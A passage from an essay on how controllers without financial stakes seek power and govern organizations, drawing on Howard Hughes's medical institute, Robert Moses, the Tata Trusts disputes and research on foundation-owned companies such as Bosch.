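Hughes made the gift to get out of a crisis. Brinkley writes in *The Richest Foundation* (1986) that Hughes would neither make important decisions nor let his executives make them, and that his senior staff were threatening to leave together. In September the secretary of the Air Force gave him 90 days to fix the problems or lose his military contracts. On the ninetieth day Hughes founded the Howard Hughes Medical Institute, whose charter dedicated it to research "for the benefit of mankind". The Air Force was satisfied, and Hughes got millions of dollars in tax deductions.

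The institute began $18 million in debt. Under a complicated set of loans and leases, it had to pay Hughes Tool, which Hughes owned, most of the money it received from Hughes Aircraft in its first ten years. In 1954, its first full year, it spent less than $45,000 on research. A physician who had treated Hughes became its medical director, and a college student became its administrator. The physician had met the student when the student was working nights as a hotel doorman. The IRS ruled in 1955 that the institute was a device for "siphoning off otherwise taxable income". It reversed the ruling in 1957, less than three months after Hughes lent $205,000, interest-free, to Vice President Richard Nixon's brother. Brinkley found no apparent reason for the reversal, but the timing does not prove that the loan caused it.

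In these years Hughes Aircraft became a leader in radar, guided missiles and communications satellites under its general manager, Pat Hyland, according to UNLV Libraries. Wernick's *Howard Hughes Medical Institute* puts total spending on medical research at only about $63 million from the institute's founding to Hughes's death in 1976, or less than $3 million a year.

Hughes died without naming a successor. In 1978 Delaware's attorney general and a relative of Hughes asked a court to appoint one. Shortly afterwards the committee that managed the institute rewrote its charter to abolish the post of trustee and put itself in charge. The court dropped the relative from the case because only the attorney general may enforce a charitable trust. According to Brown (1984), the judge in *Oberly v. Howard Hughes Medical Institute*, the company had 64,300 employees and $4.4 billion in sales by 1982.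 The institute spent $39 million on research that year, less than 1% of those sales but more than double what it spent in 1981. Brinkley reports that the institute's officers hoped the extra spending would sway the judge.

Brown held that the committee had no power to change the charter and that the court would have to name new trustees. The attorney general chose four, the institute chose four, and those eight elected a ninth. The new board concluded that it had a duty to diversify because all of the charity's wealth was in one company. Managers at Hughes Aircraft wanted to stay independent, but the board's bankers at Morgan Stanley advised that a single buyer would pay more. *'For Sale' Sign Makes Hughes Aircraft Jittery* (Los Angeles Times, 1985) reported that the ninth trustee was Morgan Stanley's retired chairman and that he had helped to pick the bank. The newspaper did not suggest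 that he profited, but an outsider would have had trouble telling whether he did.

General Motors bought the company in 1985 for $2.7 billion in cash and about $2.5 billion in stock, according to the Los Angeles Times' *GM to Repurchase Institute's Stock* (1989). The sale helped research by putting a price on the institute's holdings. Tax law required the institute to spend 3.5% of its assets each year, but while it owned a private company it could argue with the IRS about what those assets were worth. At a price of $5.2 billion, it had to spend at least $180 million a year. In a 1987 settlement, the institute paid the government $35 million and promised to spend another $500 million over ten years. The institute, now called HHMI, spent $847 million on medical research in the year to August 2025 and had net assets of $27.6 billion (HHMI, 2025).

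The 1969 act would eventually have forced a sale if it had applied. But the institute maintained that it was a medical research organization, and its president told *The Scientist* that the rules for private foundations did not cover it. As a result, the strictest American law on self-dealing did not apply to one of the most valuable companies ever to belong to an American charity for as long as the institute owned it.

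Hughes had financial reasons for the debt and the leases, but not for everything he did with the institute. In 1968 he planned to offer to move it to Las Vegas, where he was living, if the government would stop testing nuclear weapons in the Nevada desert. That year the committee adopted a bylaw allowing it to name his successors if he failed to. Hughes was furious when he found out, and in 1970 he had the bylaws revoked and forced two of the committee's three members to resign. The bylaw would not have cost him any money, since it could take effect only after his death. Brown found that Hughes had rarely used his powers as trustee, yet everyone around him knew that he insisted on keeping them.

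## Power-seeking when money is not the motive

Howard Hughes insisted on keeping powers over his institute that he seldom used and that earned him nothing. His behavior is hard to reconcile with the argument's first premise, that controllers misuse organizations mainly for money. Testing that premise requires a way to recognize controllers who want power for other reasons. They are harder to detect than controllers who want money, because they can gain power lawfully, in public and with their board's approval.

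### What power-seeking looks like

Power-seeking beyond what an organization's purpose requires has three observable signs. The first is growth that the purpose doesn't need. The second is entrenchment, such as a rule change that lets a director stay for life. The third is the removal of checks, as when a chief executive stops sending the board full accounts or gets rid of the one director who asks awkward questions.

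Each of these can have an innocent explanation. A malaria charity may expand from two countries to ten because people in all ten have malaria, and its director is then ambitious for the mission. To distinguish this ambition from a wish for power, one can ask whether she would hand over her program if another charity could treat twice as many patients with the same money. She would if she cared only about the patients, but if she wanted power she would find reasons to keep it.

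Unfortunately, a sincere believer will find reasons too. If the director is convinced that nobody fights malaria as well as she does, she will see every gain in her power as a gain for patients, and a board member who could block her as a danger to them. She isn't lying, and she may be right. An outsider who knew everything about her motives would still have to judge how much power the work needs. Of the three signs, the removal of checks is probably the most telling, because treating patients rarely requires it and it makes her mistakes harder for others to discover.

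### Three theories of growth and entrenchment

Robert Michels (1911), in *Political Parties*, studied Europe's socialist parties, above all the German Social Democrats. Their leaders were elected and publicly committed to equality, yet small groups of officials ran the parties for decades. Michels attributed this to size. Hundreds of thousands of members cannot settle daily business at a meeting, so they elect officials to do it. The officials learn to manage the budget, edit the party newspaper and set the agenda for congresses, while most members are busy with their own jobs and grateful to leave the work to others. After some years nobody else knows how to run the party, and the officials treat any threat to their own position as a threat to the party. Michels called this tendency the iron law of oligarchy.

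The main objection to Michels's law is that it has exceptions. *Union Democracy* (Lipset, Trow and Coleman, 1956) describes an American printers' union in which two permanent parties competed for office and regularly replaced each other. One reason was that defeated officers could go back to printing without losing much pay or standing. The party officials Michels studied often faced a return to the factory, so they may have held on to power partly to keep their salaries.

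William Niskanen, an economist who had worked in the US Defense Department, argued in *Bureaucracy and Representative Government* (1971) that most of what a senior official wants, including salary, reputation and power, increases with the agency's budget, so she tries to make the budget as large as she can. She can succeed because she knows what the service costs and the legislature doesn't. Suppose a legislature values a first clinic at $9.5 million a year and each further clinic at $1 million less, and every clinic costs $6 million. It should buy four, since a fifth would be worth only $5.5 million. But eight clinics are worth $48 million in total, which is also what they cost. If the official can present the choice as eight or none, the legislature has no reason to refuse, and her agency gets twice as many clinics as it should have.

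Critics doubted that officials want large budgets as such. Patrick Dunleavy argued in *Democracy, Bureaucracy and Public Choice* (1991) that senior officials would rather run a small, prestigious office close to ministers than a large one full of routine work. Niskanen himself later accepted that officials care mostly about the part of the budget they can spend freely. This makes the size of an office a poor measure of power, because an official can shed thousands of staff and gain influence.

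Michael Jensen found a similar problem in rich companies. In *Agency Costs of Free Cash Flow* (1986), he defined free cash flow as the money left over once a company has funded every project worth more than it costs. Shareholders want this money paid out as dividends, but managers prefer to spend it, since growth gives them more to control and usually higher pay. Jensen's leading example was the American oil industry, which kept spending heavily on exploration after the returns had fallen and bought businesses it knew little about. He recommended debt, because a manager who has to pay interest cannot spend the same money on expansion. He also relied on takeovers to discipline managers, a check that can't be applied to nonprofits.

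Bertrand and Mullainathan (2003) found evidence against this view in *Enjoying the Quiet Life?*. When American states passed laws that shielded companies from takeovers, managers paid higher wages and closed fewer old plants, but they also opened fewer new ones. They seem to have preferred an easier life to building a larger company.

All three theories allow for motives other than money, but none isolates them, because in each the person who gains power usually also gains or protects an income.

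### A controller who cannot be bought

Suppose Ana and Ben run identical foundations. Each foundation controls a company that makes a vaccine no one else can make, and neither Ana nor Ben may take any of the profits. Ana would give up her position for $50 million, but Ben would not give up his for any amount. Ana could not legally sell her position openly, but a buyer could offer her a lucrative consultancy after she left.

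Ana is easier to restrain than Ben. A regulator can change her mind by threatening a large enough fine, and a government that badly wants her gone could pay her to leave. Ben doesn't care about fines unless they interfere with his plans. To stop him, someone needs the authority to overrule or dismiss him, and a dismissal has to last, which is not guaranteed. OpenAI's directors dismissed Sam Altman in 2023 and reinstated him within days.

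However, a company that wants to raise the price of the vaccine, or a government that wants to deny it to a rival country, can pay Ana just as the regulator can. Ben will refuse them. The public is safer with him if his judgment is good, but he is the more dangerous of the two if it is bad, because nobody can offer him anything to change course. Founders who remove financial stakes are mostly trying to prevent controllers from being swayed by money, as Ana can be. They should make it easier to remove a controller than in an ordinary company, since they have given up one of the usual ways of influencing that person.

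### Who applies when the pay is low

Taking away the money also changes who wants the job. Suppose a foundation needs a director and every candidate could earn $300,000 a year elsewhere. If the foundation pays nothing, a candidate will apply only if something else about the job is worth at least that much to her. That could be the mission or the power. The more a candidate could earn elsewhere, the stronger this other attraction has to be, unless she is rich enough not to need a salary.

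Hanna and Wang (2014), in *Dishonesty and Selection into Public Service*, apply much the same reasoning to government jobs in India, with bribes in place of power. In 2012 they asked 669 final-year students in Bangalore to roll a die 42 times in private and record each result. Students earned half a rupee per point, so they could gain by overstating their rolls. About 34% reported totals that an honest person would reach roughly one time in a hundred. Students who cheated were 6.3% more likely to want a government job, and students who gave less to charity in another game also tended to prefer government work.

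Hanna and Wang then tested whether scores on the dice task predicted behavior at work. They gave the task to 165 government nurses, who received candy instead of cash, and compared their scores with records from surprise attendance checks. Nurses with above-median scores were 7.1% more likely to be fraudulently absent.

*Sustaining Honesty in Public Service* (Barfort, Harmon and colleagues, 2019) found the opposite pattern in Denmark. In the study, 862 students of law, economics and political science guessed a die roll in their heads, saw the result, and only then reported their guess. Each student did this 40 times and earned about 33 cents for each correct guess reported. An honest student is right one time in six, so the researchers could estimate how often each student lied as (6/5) × (Y/40 − 1/6), where Y is the number of correct guesses reported. A student who claimed 20 correct guesses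 has an estimated cheat rate of 40%. Students who ranked public administration in their top two of eight kinds of job had an estimated cheat rate of 36%, compared with 46% for the others.

Pay seems to be part of the explanation. Danish graduates in these fields start on about $830 a month less in the public sector, whereas in many countries with widespread corruption, government jobs pay more than private ones. Barfort and colleagues asked the students to choose between the two sectors under nine pay gaps. When the private job paid about $3,300 more a month, the students who chose the public sector cheated 31% of the time and the rest 43%. The difference shrank as public pay rose, and it reversed once the public job paid about $1,700 a month more. The pay gaps were hypothetical, but the pattern suggests that low pay can keep out people who care most about money.

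Low pay can also keep out good people. In 2011 the Mexican government needed to hire 350 people for a development program, according to EDI's *State of Science State Capacity* (2018). In *Strengthening State Capabilities*, Dal Bó, Finan and Rossi (2013) studied the recruitment drive, which advertised a monthly salary of 5,000 pesos at some randomly chosen sites and 3,750 at others. The higher salary attracted applicants with higher IQ scores and no less motivation for public work. It also made people more likely to accept an offer, and they estimated that raising pay by 1% increases the supply of willing workers by about 2%.

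The three results are compatible, because pay is only one of the things a job offers. When pay falls, the people who still apply are those who most want the other things. In India these may include bribes, while in Denmark bribes are rare and the main attraction may be the work itself. The Mexican study varied the pay and tested applicants with exams, so it is better evidence about their ability and motivation than about how they behave when they can cheat unseen. A job controlling valuable technology also offers power, and none of these studies measured how much people wanted that.

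They also studied people who chose their jobs, so they cannot show what power does to someone who never sought it. Bendahan, Zehnder and colleagues (2015), in *Leader corruption depends on power and testosterone*, tested this by appointing leaders at random. In their first experiment, 162 of 478 students at a Swiss university became leaders and divided money between themselves and one or three followers in the same room. By default, a leader with one follower got 220 points and the follower got 190. The leader could choose a selfish option that raised her payout by 50 points and cut the follower's by 60. Some leaders had a further option that raised their payout by 150 points and cut their followers' combined payout by 180. Leaders had a predicted 39% chance of choosing selfishly with one follower and three options, and a 78% chance with three followers and four options.

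Some of this increase may have little to do with power, because the extra option tripled the reward for selfishness. Leaders with three followers also spread the same total loss over more people, so each follower lost less and the choice may have seemed less cruel. In a second experiment, 240 students first said what a responsible leader should do, and only about 3% endorsed the selfish option. Bendahan and colleagues found that honest leaders at first made fewer selfish choices, but honesty did not protect them from the effect of having more power. Corruption was highest among leaders with both high power and high testosterone.

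These leaders used their power to take money, which a foundation's director is not allowed to do. The experiment is therefore better evidence for strict rules on self-dealing than for any claim about people who want power for its own sake.

These studies cannot predict how a particular chief executive will behave. Most of the subjects were students making decisions about a few dollars, with no board overseeing them and no risk to their careers. Differences between groups also say little about individuals. In Denmark, the gap between the two groups was 10 percentage points, but the standard deviation of individual cheat rates was 39 points. A government that hires thousands of clerks will benefit from a slightly more honest pool of applicants, but a foundation that chooses one chair from the same pool could still easily pick a dishonest one.

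### Robert Moses

Between 1924 and 1968, Robert Moses decided where many of the New York region's bridges, highways and parks would go. He ran for office only once, for governor of New York in 1934, and lost badly. Robert Caro's biography *The Power Broker* (1974), still the most influential account, describes how he held as many as twelve city and state posts at once. He took no salary for most of them. Caro concluded that Moses was honest about money, although his authorities provided him with chauffeurs and private dining rooms.

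Moses was skilled at drafting laws. In 1924 he wrote the bill that created the Long Island State Park Commission and became its president. His term was six years, while New York's governors served two, so a new governor could not simply replace him. His most important base of power was the Triborough Bridge Authority, a public authority set up in 1933 to finish one large bridge. Its founders expected it to sell bonds, repay them from tolls, and then shut down and hand the bridge to the city.

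The bridge opened in 1936, and the tolls brought in far more than expected. Moses then drafted amendments that let the authority issue new bonds and build other projects. As long as it kept borrowing, it never had to close. He also had the authority's powers written into its contracts with bondholders. The US Constitution forbids states from passing laws that impair contracts, so the legislature could no longer take those powers back without risking a lawsuit from the bondholders. Jensen saw debt as a way to discipline managers, but it protected Moses. The tolls easily covered the bondholders' interest, so they had no reason to object to the next bridge.

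Moses also used other people's interest in money. Caro describes how Moses directed insurance premiums, legal fees and bond business to politicians and bankers, and how his construction projects won him the support of unions. These groups then had their own reasons to defend him. Barring Moses alone from private gain would have changed very little, since he wasn't taking any.

Caro's account includes all three signs of power-seeking: the authority outgrew its original purpose, its bond contracts made Moses hard to remove, and it kept its records from the public. The people harmed included the residents of East Tremont, a Bronx neighborhood. In the 1950s, Moses routed one mile of an expressway through 1,530 of their apartments. The residents proposed a nearby route that would have spared almost all of these homes, but he refused to consider it.

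Moses published a long reply to Caro in 1974, accusing him of many errors and arguing that nobody can build in a crowded city without moving people. In *Robert Moses and the Modern City* (2007), edited by Hilary Ballon and Kenneth Jackson, several historians defend Moses, arguing that his public works helped New York recover from its later decline and that other American cities built highways through neighborhoods without anyone like him. Federal money paid for much of the highway building, and Moses created hundreds of playgrounds, which nobody could have built to get rich.

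This is a good defense against the charge that Moses ruined New York, but a weaker one against the charge that he sought too much power. Other cities' highways do not explain why his authority had to put its powers beyond the legislature's reach. He would presumably have replied that elected politicians would have delayed or canceled his projects, and he may well have believed it.

Removing Moses took unusual luck. For decades he had won arguments by threatening to resign. When he tried this on Governor Nelson Rockefeller in 1962, Rockefeller accepted the resignation, and Moses lost his state park posts. He kept Triborough until 1968, when Rockefeller merged it into a new transport authority. The bondholders' trustee was Chase Manhattan Bank, whose head was the governor's brother David, and it sued to stop the merger but then settled.

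Moses's career shows that the first premise is false as a general rule. He didn't want the money, yet he built and defended an empire for over forty years. It helped him that the organizations had no owners, because no shareholder could ask for the surplus tolls. A single career can't show how often unpaid controllers behave this way, and Moses is famous partly because he was exceptional.

### The Tata Trusts

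Moses could usually get his way inside his organizations, but the trustees who control Tata Sons have spent much of the past decade fighting one another and the company's managers. A group of charities called the Tata Trusts owns 66% of Tata Sons, the holding company of India's largest conglomerate. The charities own that stake, but the trustees have some personal financial stakes too, since Noel Tata, who chairs the Trusts, owns about 1% of Tata Sons, and the company pays its board members.

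The company's articles of association, its internal rulebook, let the Trusts nominate a third of the directors as long as they own at least 40% of the shares. Major decisions need the support of a majority of these nominees. This veto has been central to each dispute.

In October 2016 the board of Tata Sons dismissed its chairman, Cyrus Mistry, whose family's company owned about 18% of the shares. His predecessor, Ratan Tata, who chaired the Trusts at the time, temporarily replaced him. Mistry wrote to the directors that the Trusts had reduced him to a lame duck. By his account, two of the Trusts' nominees once left a board meeting for almost an hour to get instructions from Ratan Tata. Tata Sons replied that Mistry was the one gathering power. It accused him of reducing the number of its representatives on the boards of its operating companies until he was its main link to them, and of leaving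 the group too dependent on dividends from its software business. In 2021 India's Supreme Court ruled for Tata Sons and upheld the rules that gave the Trusts their veto.

Ratan Tata died in October 2024, and his half-brother Noel succeeded him at the Trusts. That month the trustees resolved to renew one another's terms without a time limit. This was plainly entrenchment, though they could argue that it protected the charities from outside pressure. In September 2025 four trustees refused to renew Vijay Singh's nomination to the Tata Sons board. They complained that the Trusts' nominees told them too little about the company, and they wanted a seat for one of the four, Mehli Mistry. Noel Tata and another trustee, Venu Srinivasan, blocked his appointment. The four saw the dispute as a fight for information they needed to do their duty, while Noel Tata's allies saw it as an attempt to seize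 control. In October the trustees declined to renew Mistry's term as a trustee, despite the 2024 resolution, and he left.

By 2026 Noel Tata and Srinivasan were on opposite sides. N. Chandrasekaran, the chairman of Tata Sons, had said in August that he would not seek another term. The Hitavada's *Boardroom battle* (2026) reported that India's central bank then rejected the company's request to avoid a stock-market listing, and that directors wanted Chandrasekaran to stay to reassure investors. On September 17 the board reappointed him by four votes to one. Joshi's *No relief for Tata Trusts* (2026) reported that Noel Tata voted against him, that Srinivasan voted for him, and that the acting chair used a tie-breaking vote.

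The Trusts, which have two nominees on the board, called the decision invalid. They argued that "majority amongst two is two and not one" (The Hitavada, *Tata Trusts challenges Chandrasekaran’s reappointment*, 2026). On this reading, a casting vote cannot settle a split between the nominees, so either nominee can block a major decision. Tata Sons maintained that a majority of the board had properly reappointed Chandrasekaran.

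Srinivasan made a different complaint, asking the state's charity regulator to investigate the Sir Dorabji Tata Trust, one of the largest of the Trusts. According to The New Indian Express' *Tata Sons boardroom feud spills into Tata Trusts* (2026), he said that, the day before the vote, the trust had issued a resolution to stop him from taking part.

The Trusts proposed merging two operating companies into Tata Sons so that it could avoid a listing and stay private, according to The New Indian Express' *Tata Trusts propose Tata Sons rejig to retain holding company's private status* (2026). In late November, two of the trusts sued in the Bombay High Court to stop Chandrasekaran from using a casting vote at the next board meeting if their nominees split again, according to The Hitavada's *Tata Trusts’ battle reaches HC doorstep* (2026). The judge let the meeting go ahead but made its decisions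 subject to the outcome of the case, which he will next hear on January 21, 2027. On November 30, Chandrasekaran used his casting vote to approve the listing plan over Noel Tata's dissent, according to The New Indian Express' *Tata Sons board approves listing plan* (2026). Rediff's *Tata Sons board backs listing, rejects Noel Tata's restructuring plan* (2026) reported that the board also rejected the restructuring and agreed to look for ways to let the Mistry family's company cash in some of its shares.

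Money matters here, especially to the Mistry family, but it explains little of what the trustees have done to one another. Noel Tata and Srinivasan can both sincerely say that they are protecting the charities, Tata by keeping the company under the charities' control and Srinivasan by giving the company stable leadership. The veto can reasonably be defended because it protects the charities' 66% whoever the trustees are. If Srinivasan's account is right, the resolution of September 16 is harder to defend, because it would have protected one trustee's view from another's vote.

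## Foundation-owned firms: what moves directors who cannot profit

The Tata trustees have fought hard over a company whose profits mostly go to charity, so people with little to gain can clearly care about who runs a business. This doesn't show that they run it well. The third premise of the argument for removing financial stakes is that controllers without a stake still do the work and follow the mission. Agency theory gives reasons to doubt even that they do the work, because a director who earns nothing extra from a good decision has little reason to study the accounts or dismiss a chief executive she likes. Denmark is a good place to check, because foundations there have controlled large companies for generations.

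### Directors nobody can dismiss

The directors of a Danish foundation have unusually safe jobs, since they usually choose their own successors and no takeover can remove them. They also earn little. Hansmann and Thomsen found that they received an average of $13,593 a year, compared with $42,162 for directors of listed companies that no foundation controlled. One in ten foundation directors received nothing. However, the companies that foundations own have their own boards and pay them normally. At the 14 that were listed, company directors earned about $76,000, almost exactly what directors earned at the 14 largest other listed companies. The Danish model therefore removes financial incentives only at the top level of control.

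Ambition doesn't explain much either. Foundation directors are 64 on average, nearly ten years older than directors elsewhere, so few can be hoping to impress a future employer. Yet Thomsen (2018) explains in *Foundation Ownership and Firm Performance* that their duties include at least choosing the company's directors and approving mergers and share issues, and that most also want a say in its strategy and choice of chief executive.

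Thomsen reports that companies do no better, and if anything slightly worse, under foundation boards that outsiders appoint. The Royal Danish Academy of Sciences, for example, appoints the whole board of the Carlsberg Foundation. One might expect directors to work harder when someone outside the foundation appoints them, but the companies' results don't show a benefit.

### Scoring the boards

To find out what makes some of these boards more effective than others, Hansmann and Thomsen studied 110 Danish companies from 2003 to 2008. They gave each company one point for each of these features:

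- No more than two people sit on both the foundation's board and the company's.
- Private investors own some of the company's shares.
- The company's shares trade on the stock exchange.
- The foundation controls more than one company.
- The foundation's office has a different address from the company's.
- The foundation's charter gives it a general charitable purpose.

The highest possible score is 5, because they counted private investors only at unlisted companies. They measured profitability by return on assets, operating profit as a percentage of total assets.

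| Score | Average return on assets | Share of observations |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.3% | 6% |
| 1 | 2.9% | 26% |
| 2 | 4.1% | 37% |
| 3 | 6.1% | 18% |
| 4 | 9.7% | 8% |
| 5 | 12.6% | 5% |

High-scoring companies also tended to be larger. After adjusting for size, age, industry and year, Hansmann and Thomsen found that each extra point was associated with a return about 1.1 percentage points higher. By that estimate, a company with a score of 4 would earn 3.3 percentage points more than one with a score of 1, about half the difference in the table. The average return was 5%, so this is still a large difference.

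High profits might lead to high scores, rather than the reverse, since a profitable company can more easily afford a separate office for its foundation. Hansmann and Thomsen doubt that this explains most of the link. Founders seem to have chosen many of these features more or less by accident, depending on their family circumstances and whom they knew, and conversations with directors suggested that few had thought about the effect on profits. Hansmann and Thomsen also calculated scores for 1998, which predicted profits in 2003–2008 about as well as the current scores did. Profits in 1998 predicted neither higher profits nor higher scores later.

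This makes it unlikely that recent profits produced the scores. But foundations rarely change these features, so a company's 1998 score was usually much the same as its later one. A founder who built an unusually good company in 1950, for example, might also have designed an unusually good board. Comparing each company with itself over time would deal with this problem. When Hansmann and Thomsen did this, the effect fell to 0.06 points, but so few scores had changed that the margin of error ran from about −1.9 to 2.0, which is compatible with both no effect and the original 1.1.

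The most direct evidence that these boards do their work comes from changes of chief executive. Each extra point on the index raised the odds that a company would change its chief executive in a given year by about 60%, and the link seemed stronger when profits were poor. However, the data could not separate dismissals from retirements. Only about 6.5% of the companies changed their chief executive in an average year, compared with 17% in a study of American companies that Hansmann and Thomsen cite. This low rate could reflect either patient owners or lazy ones.

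### Distance or loyalty?

The link could come from the board's distance from the company's managers or from its loyalty to the founder. Hansmann and Thomsen favor loyalty, because distance doesn't give a poorly paid director a reason to make the effort.

Hansmann and Thomsen also found that companies earned about 2.5 points more when a member of the founder's family sat on the foundation's board, which loyalty to the founder explains better than distance between the foundation and the company does. Companies earned about 2.8 points less when the foundation had its own full-time chief executive, even though such a person should add distance. Hansmann and Thomsen suggest that the executive may become absorbed in the company and get the board more involved too. A general charitable purpose made no clear difference on its own, so there was little sign that directors work harder because the profits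 go to good causes.

The two boards can also be too separate. Companies earned only 3.5% where the boards had no members in common, slightly less than where the foundation's board was all company insiders. They earned the most, 9.4%, where insiders made up no more than a quarter of the foundation's board. The foundation's board apparently needs one or two members who know what is going on inside the company.

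Two groups of banks without celebrated founders suggest that a board's independence matters more than loyalty to a founder's memory. Denmark's foundation-owned banks, about ten of which were operating during the study but were left out of it, did badly, as the loyalty explanation would predict. Some took excessive risks and failed in the 2008 financial crisis, and critics partly blamed the foundations' directors for not watching them closely enough. Danish law had filled the foundations' boards with the banks' own directors. In Norway, depositors and other groups helped choose the directors of savings banks that had no owners. Thomsen describes a study by Bøhren and Josefsen, which found that these banks earned 0.88% on their assets from 1985 to 2002, while banks with shareholders earned 0.32%. The ownerless banks also came through a national banking crisis in better shape because they had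 been more cautious.

Neither explanation accounts for outside investors, who still have money at stake. Two of the six features in the index indicate that such investors own part of the company. Companies wholly owned by their foundation earned 3.7%, while those in which the foundation held between half and three-quarters of the equity earned 9.9%. Outside investors cannot outvote the foundation, but they can complain, and a falling share price can embarrass directors. Hansmann and Thomsen found that the index was still linked with profits when they removed any one feature, but they did not report removing both outside-ownership features at once.

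Other studies disagree about whether outside investors help. Schröder and Thomsen found that return on assets was about 3.4 percentage points higher at unlisted foundation-owned companies than at listed ones. Block, Jarchow and colleagues, in *Performance of foundation-owned firms in Germany*, found no significant difference. If outside investors do help, Denmark's results are partly due to people who kept a financial stake.

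### Are these companies as profitable as others?

To see whether foundations do as well as ordinary owners, Schröder and Thomsen studied 296 listed companies around the world from 2001 to 2020 (4,466 company-years). In 97 of them, a foundation was the largest owner and had at least 20% of the votes. These 97 earned 2.4 to 2.8 percentage points more on their assets than companies of similar size in the same industries. For a company with $1 billion in assets, that is an extra $24 million to $28 million a year.

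Most of this gap depends on how one measures profit. The larger figures leave out depreciation and amortization, the cost of assets losing value over time. When Schröder and Thomsen counted that cost, the gap shrank to between 0.3 and 0.6 points, or $3 million to $6 million a year. The smaller figures are probably fairer, because foundation-owned companies invested more, and companies that invest heavily have more depreciation.

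The mix of countries also differed between the two groups. Japanese companies supplied 21% of the observations in the comparison group but only 1% of those for foundation-owned companies. If Japanese companies earned less for some unrelated reason, the comparison would overstate the benefit of foundation ownership. The main analysis adjusts for each country's economic growth and legal tradition, but not for other national differences. Schröder and Thomsen say that matching companies by country as well gave similar results.

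Founders may have given foundations their best companies, since few people would want to preserve a failing one permanently. Schröder and Thomsen reply that the foundations had held their stakes for 44 years on average, and that unusually high profits normally fade much sooner. They also found stronger results at companies that foundations had owned for more than 45 years than at those with a shorter history. This is a good answer to the concern about which companies founders gave away, but it doesn't account for which ones survived. They started from ownership records for 2020, so companies that had already failed, or that their foundations had sold, could easily be missing. The companies that foundations have owned longest would then look best partly because the worst ones are gone.

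A better test is to follow companies as they change owners. Thomsen describes a Danish study in which Kuhn and Thomsen compared companies that switched to foundation ownership with similar companies that did not. They found no significant effect on performance.

German results are slightly less favorable. *Foundation owned firms* (Draheim and Franke, 2017) compared 164 foundation-owned companies with 757 similar companies from 2003 to 2012. The median return on assets was 11% lower at the foundation-owned companies, a difference that could be due to chance. After adjusting for size, debt and risk, Draheim and Franke found a statistically clearer shortfall, but still considered it fairly small. They defined foundation ownership loosely. A foundation with only 2% of the votes could qualify, and about a third of the foundations lacked a majority.

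Draheim and Franke also examined who gains when no owner is pressing for profit. Managers didn't seem to, since top executives earned no more per person than at other companies. Average employee pay was also about the same. But the typical foundation-owned company spent a 31% higher share of its revenue on staff, which suggests that it relied more on workers and less on machines and outside suppliers, and that the profit it gave up went toward jobs.

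Germany also allows family foundations, which can pay money to the founder's relatives and so restore some of the personal interest that a charitable foundation removes. Block and colleagues found that companies under family foundations were more profitable than those under charitable ones. In their international sample, Schröder and Thomsen found no clear difference in return on assets, but profit margins were higher under charitable foundations. It therefore remains unclear whether a financial interest makes the people who control these companies better at their work.

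Schröder and Thomsen received support for some of this research from foundations including Carlsberg, Lundbeck and William Demant, all of which control companies. Thomsen also received money from the Novo Nordisk Foundation, and he has written or co-written much of the Danish research. The paper includes the less flattering profit figures in its appendix, but its summary leads with the flattering ones. None of this makes the results wrong, but researchers without such funding should repeat the work.

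Even so, studies in several countries give little support to the prediction that companies will decay under directors who cannot profit. Large foundation-owned companies waste little or no more than others do. That supports the first half of the third premise, but Draheim and Franke point out that managers and employees may keep a company profitable simply because competition threatens their jobs, in which case the foundation's directors hardly matter. A company whose technology nobody else can supply faces much less competition. If competition is what keeps foundation-owned brewers and makers of car parts profitable, the findings about them will not carry over to that company.

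### Growth, takeovers and the wish to keep control

A good return on assets shows that a company wastes little, but it doesn't measure how the company treats people who depend on it. A monopoly can earn an excellent return by overcharging them. Testing whether directors without a stake also show restraint requires looking at how they use their control.

Takeovers can reveal empire-building, because an empire-builder will pay too much for another company. Schröder and Thomsen examined 196 takeovers and measured how far the buyer's share price beat the American stock market in the days around the announcement. Over seven days, foundation-owned buyers beat it by 1.2% on average and other buyers by 0.93%. Over eleven days, the figures were 1.4% and 0.7%. For a buyer worth $10 billion, the differences are worth $27 million and $70 million.

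Adjusting for the buyer's country, the target's industry and the features of the deal widened the gap to between 4.5 and 4.9 percentage points, or more than $450 million for the same buyer. The adjustment is not very reliable, because it made the gap at least six times larger in a sample of fewer than 200 deals. It is safer to conclude that investors thought no worse of takeovers by foundation-owned companies than of other takeovers.

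Foundation-owned companies also grow more slowly. Thomsen cites a study of Danish companies from 2000 to 2012, in which foundation-owned companies grew by 4.8% a year and others by 6.7%. At those rates, a foundation-owned company would grow by about 75% in twelve years, while an ordinary one would more than double in size.

These directors do not look like empire-builders, perhaps because they want to protect the foundation's control rather than because they are modest. Paying for a takeover with new shares dilutes that control, and borrowing puts it at risk if business turns bad. Thomsen thinks this is one reason foundation-owned firms grow more slowly, and Schröder and Thomsen explain their takeover results in much the same way. If they are right, the foundations show less of one sign of power-seeking, unneeded growth, because they care so much about another, keeping a position that nobody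 can take from them.

Keeping profits inside the company serves the same purpose, since a company with plenty of its own money doesn't need outside investors. Draheim and Franke report that Bosch paid out about 3% of its net income to its owners, compared with about 40% at Germany's largest listed companies. Such a low payout leaves less for charity, and it is what worried Jensen about companies with free cash flow.

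### Bosch: all the votes and almost none of the equity

Bosch is one of the world's largest suppliers of car parts. A charity, the Robert Bosch Stiftung, owns about 94% of the company but has no votes. A separate partnership, Robert Bosch Industrietreuhand, holds about 93% of the votes and roughly 0.01% of the equity. Thomsen suspects that tax law explains the split, because the state of Baden-Württemberg exempts a charitable foundation from tax only if it stays out of managing its company.

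Bosch has prospered since the 1960s under the control of a partnership that holds 0.01% of its equity. The formula that Bebchuk and his colleagues devised for controllers with small stakes predicts disaster under this arrangement, because the partnership should prefer a worse project whenever its own benefit exceeds about one ten-thousandth of the value lost. The controllers have also been willing to make unpleasant decisions. In 2025 the company announced 13,000 job cuts, mostly in its German car-parts business.

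Reputation, professional pride and loyalty to Robert Bosch's wishes must therefore have some influence on the people who hold the votes. But these people are also close to the company. Hermann Scholl, Franz Fehrenbach and Stefan Asenkerschbaumer, who have led the partnership in turn, had all been senior Bosch executives, and each also chaired the company's supervisory board. They understood the technology better than most outsiders, but they were judging plans that they or their close colleagues had made.

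Bosch was involved in the diesel emissions scandal even though the people at the top could not have taken home any of the profit. The company had supplied about 17 million engine controllers to carmakers, and some contained software that let cars emit more nitrogen oxides than the rules allowed. In 2019 prosecutors in Stuttgart fined Bosch €90 million for negligent supervision. Removing financial stakes at the top had not changed the incentives of Bosch's engineers and sales staff, who still had customers to please and careers to think about.

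### Zeiss and Ernst Abbe's statute

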